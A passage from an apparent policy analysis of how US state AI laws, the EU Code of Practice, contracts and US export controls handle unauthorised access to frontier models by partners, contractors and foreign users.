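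A law could require developers to report unauthorised use only of models they have restricted for safety reasons. This would produce few reports, and a regulator could use them to warn other developers that rely on the same vendor. A duty to report all unauthorised use would be unworkable. Anthropic bans millions of accounts a year, and a stolen key for an ordinary model rarely needs a regulator's attention.

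### When a partner, contractor or customer is at fault

All three state laws require the company that trained a model to report incidents involving it. A cloud provider that runs another company's model does not have to report them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also train models, but a developer has to report only incidents involving its own models. If a rogue Amazon employee copied Claude's weights and somebody was injured as a result, Anthropic would have to file the report.

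Anthropic's reporting deadline would depend on when it learned of the theft. Amazon's staff could know for months before then, because Anthropic can't see Bedrock's logs and the state laws don't require Amazon to tell Anthropic. Amazon could report the theft to the authorities itself, since all three states accept reports from the public. But officials must review developers' reports and can choose whether to review anyone else's.

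Contractors who test models get little attention in these laws. A developer has to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, but giving the model to another company mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment. A vendor's staff can therefore use a model before the developer has published anything about it.

Under New York's law, a developer can still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, see this as a way to soften liability, because a developer can separate what it controlled from what a third party did. This could matter a great deal after a vendor's mistake. But the clause concerns blame for the harm, so it wouldn't excuse a developer that failed to report on time.

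Only the states' attorneys general can sue for penalties under these laws. A hospital harmed by an intruder's use of a model would have to sue under other law, such as negligence, and might have trouble proving that the developer, the vendor or the cloud company was careless.

The EU's AI Act divides duties among the developer of a model, the company that builds a product on it, and the organisation that uses the product. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that this division works poorly for AI agents because each company sees only part of what happens. They call this the "many hands" problem and think requiring providers to disclose information doesn't solve it.

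Gardhouse and colleagues write about agents in general, but stolen access creates a similar difficulty. If someone misuses a model through a product such as GitHub Copilot, there may be no single company that can trace the requests to a person. Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the Act gives relatively little attention to misuse, while the Code requires extensive measures against it.

The Code partly connects these companies by requiring developers that sign it to tell customers and other businesses how to report serious incidents, and to check news reports and social media for signs of them. These requirements would have been useful in April, when Anthropic apparently learned about the Discord group from a journalist. But the Code can't require a company that hasn't signed it to report anything.

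The EU's Code of Practice is also clearer about who counts as an insider. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that developers have to name the attackers their security should stop, including insiders. The Code defines insider threats by access to sensitive resources, not by employer, so a cloud company's staff could count. Anthropic and Habryka might have avoided much of their argument with a definition like this. The Code's outside attackers are roughly those of RAND's SL3, but with no existing access. The Discord group had a member with a working login, so it was closer to an insider threat, although its members don't seem to have been hostile.

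The remaining questions are mostly for contracts:

- how soon a partner has to tell the developer about a suspected intrusion
- how long the partner keeps its logs, and whether the developer can see them
- whether the developer can test the partner's access controls
- who pays if an intruder causes harm

A contract that required notice within 24 hours would also start the developer's legal deadline sooner. Anthropic's contracts with its cloud partners and with the vendor in the April case aren't public, so it's unclear what they require. Contracts give the companies no reason to inform the government. If a contractor lends out a login, Anthropic may have a claim against the vendor, but the two can settle it privately.

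### Is using a model over the internet an export?

The US government can also use export controls to restrict who uses a model, as it did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It is uncertain whether export law gives the government that power.

US export rules cover goods, software and technology that leave the country. They also cover "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there. Northgate would be exporting harrier-4's weights if it sent them to a server in Germany. If an engineer in Germany sends prompts to harrier-4 on a server in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia and only text crosses the border. The Commerce Department has advised since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet is a service and not in itself an export.

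A model's answer could contain controlled technology, such as instructions for making a missile part. Sending that answer abroad might count as an export, which would be a reason to control such answers but not all use of the model.

The Commerce Department gave no official public explanation for the June directive. Duncan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* that the department's letter to Anthropic cited powers to control technology that officials believe could reach a foreign military or spy agency. Such powers let the department tell a single company that it needs a licence without first writing an industry-wide rule.

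There is a good practical argument for reading these powers broadly. A foreign intelligence service that could prompt Mythos 5 without limit would get much of what it would gain from having the weights. If export law covered the weights but not their use, the service could get that access by opening an account.

The Commerce Department may not already have the power to control foreigners' remote access to restricted technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to grant that power, mainly to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the department already had this power, though its supporters could reply that Congress sometimes confirms an existing power to prevent lawsuits. The department's January 2025 rule on advanced models controlled exports of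 weights, but four months later the department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

The case for restricting foreign nationals inside the United States is even weaker for ordinary users. The directive covered both a French engineer who works on Anthropic's code and a French accountant in Seattle who asks Fable 5 to fix a spreadsheet. The engineer may well receive technology that the deemed-export rules could cover, but it isn't obvious that the accountant does.

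On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying that the action appeared to be "a significant new application of export control authorities". They asked what analysis had preceded it and how Anthropic's models differed from others. OpenAI also had a model with strong hacking abilities, and the lawmakers asked how a developer could tell whether it would face similar action.

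In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand, five Democratic senators asked whether the administration would again use export controls against foreign nationals in the United States, and how that would fit with existing law and court decisions. They also asked what chance a company would have to present evidence or appeal. CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks* (2026) reports that none of the offices the senators wrote to responded immediately to its request for comment.

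The senators also asked about informal pressure, including whether officials had demanded changes to models by threatening export controls. They had some reason for concern, since Duncan reports that officials considered controls over SK Telecom's access to Mythos and held off when Anthropic revoked that access. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June after talks with the administration. If a company gives in to a threat, it never receives a formal order, so a court may have nothing to review.

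Both letters mainly object to how the government made its decision and how much the decision restricted. Neither claims outright that remote use can never be an export. The senators wanted Congress to pass a law with public standards, because the existing executive order on frontier models provides only for voluntary review before release. The dispute over the directive ended in negotiation, so no court had to decide whether remote use is an export.

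The answer would also affect how developers respond to intruders. If remote use of a controlled model is an export, use from abroad through a stolen login may be an unlicensed export. It's unclear whether the developer would be liable for a user it never approved. But the Commerce Department is usually more lenient with companies that report their own violations, so a developer worried about liability would have a reason to tell the government even if nobody had been hurt. This reason did not exist in April, because Mythos Preview was not under export controls.
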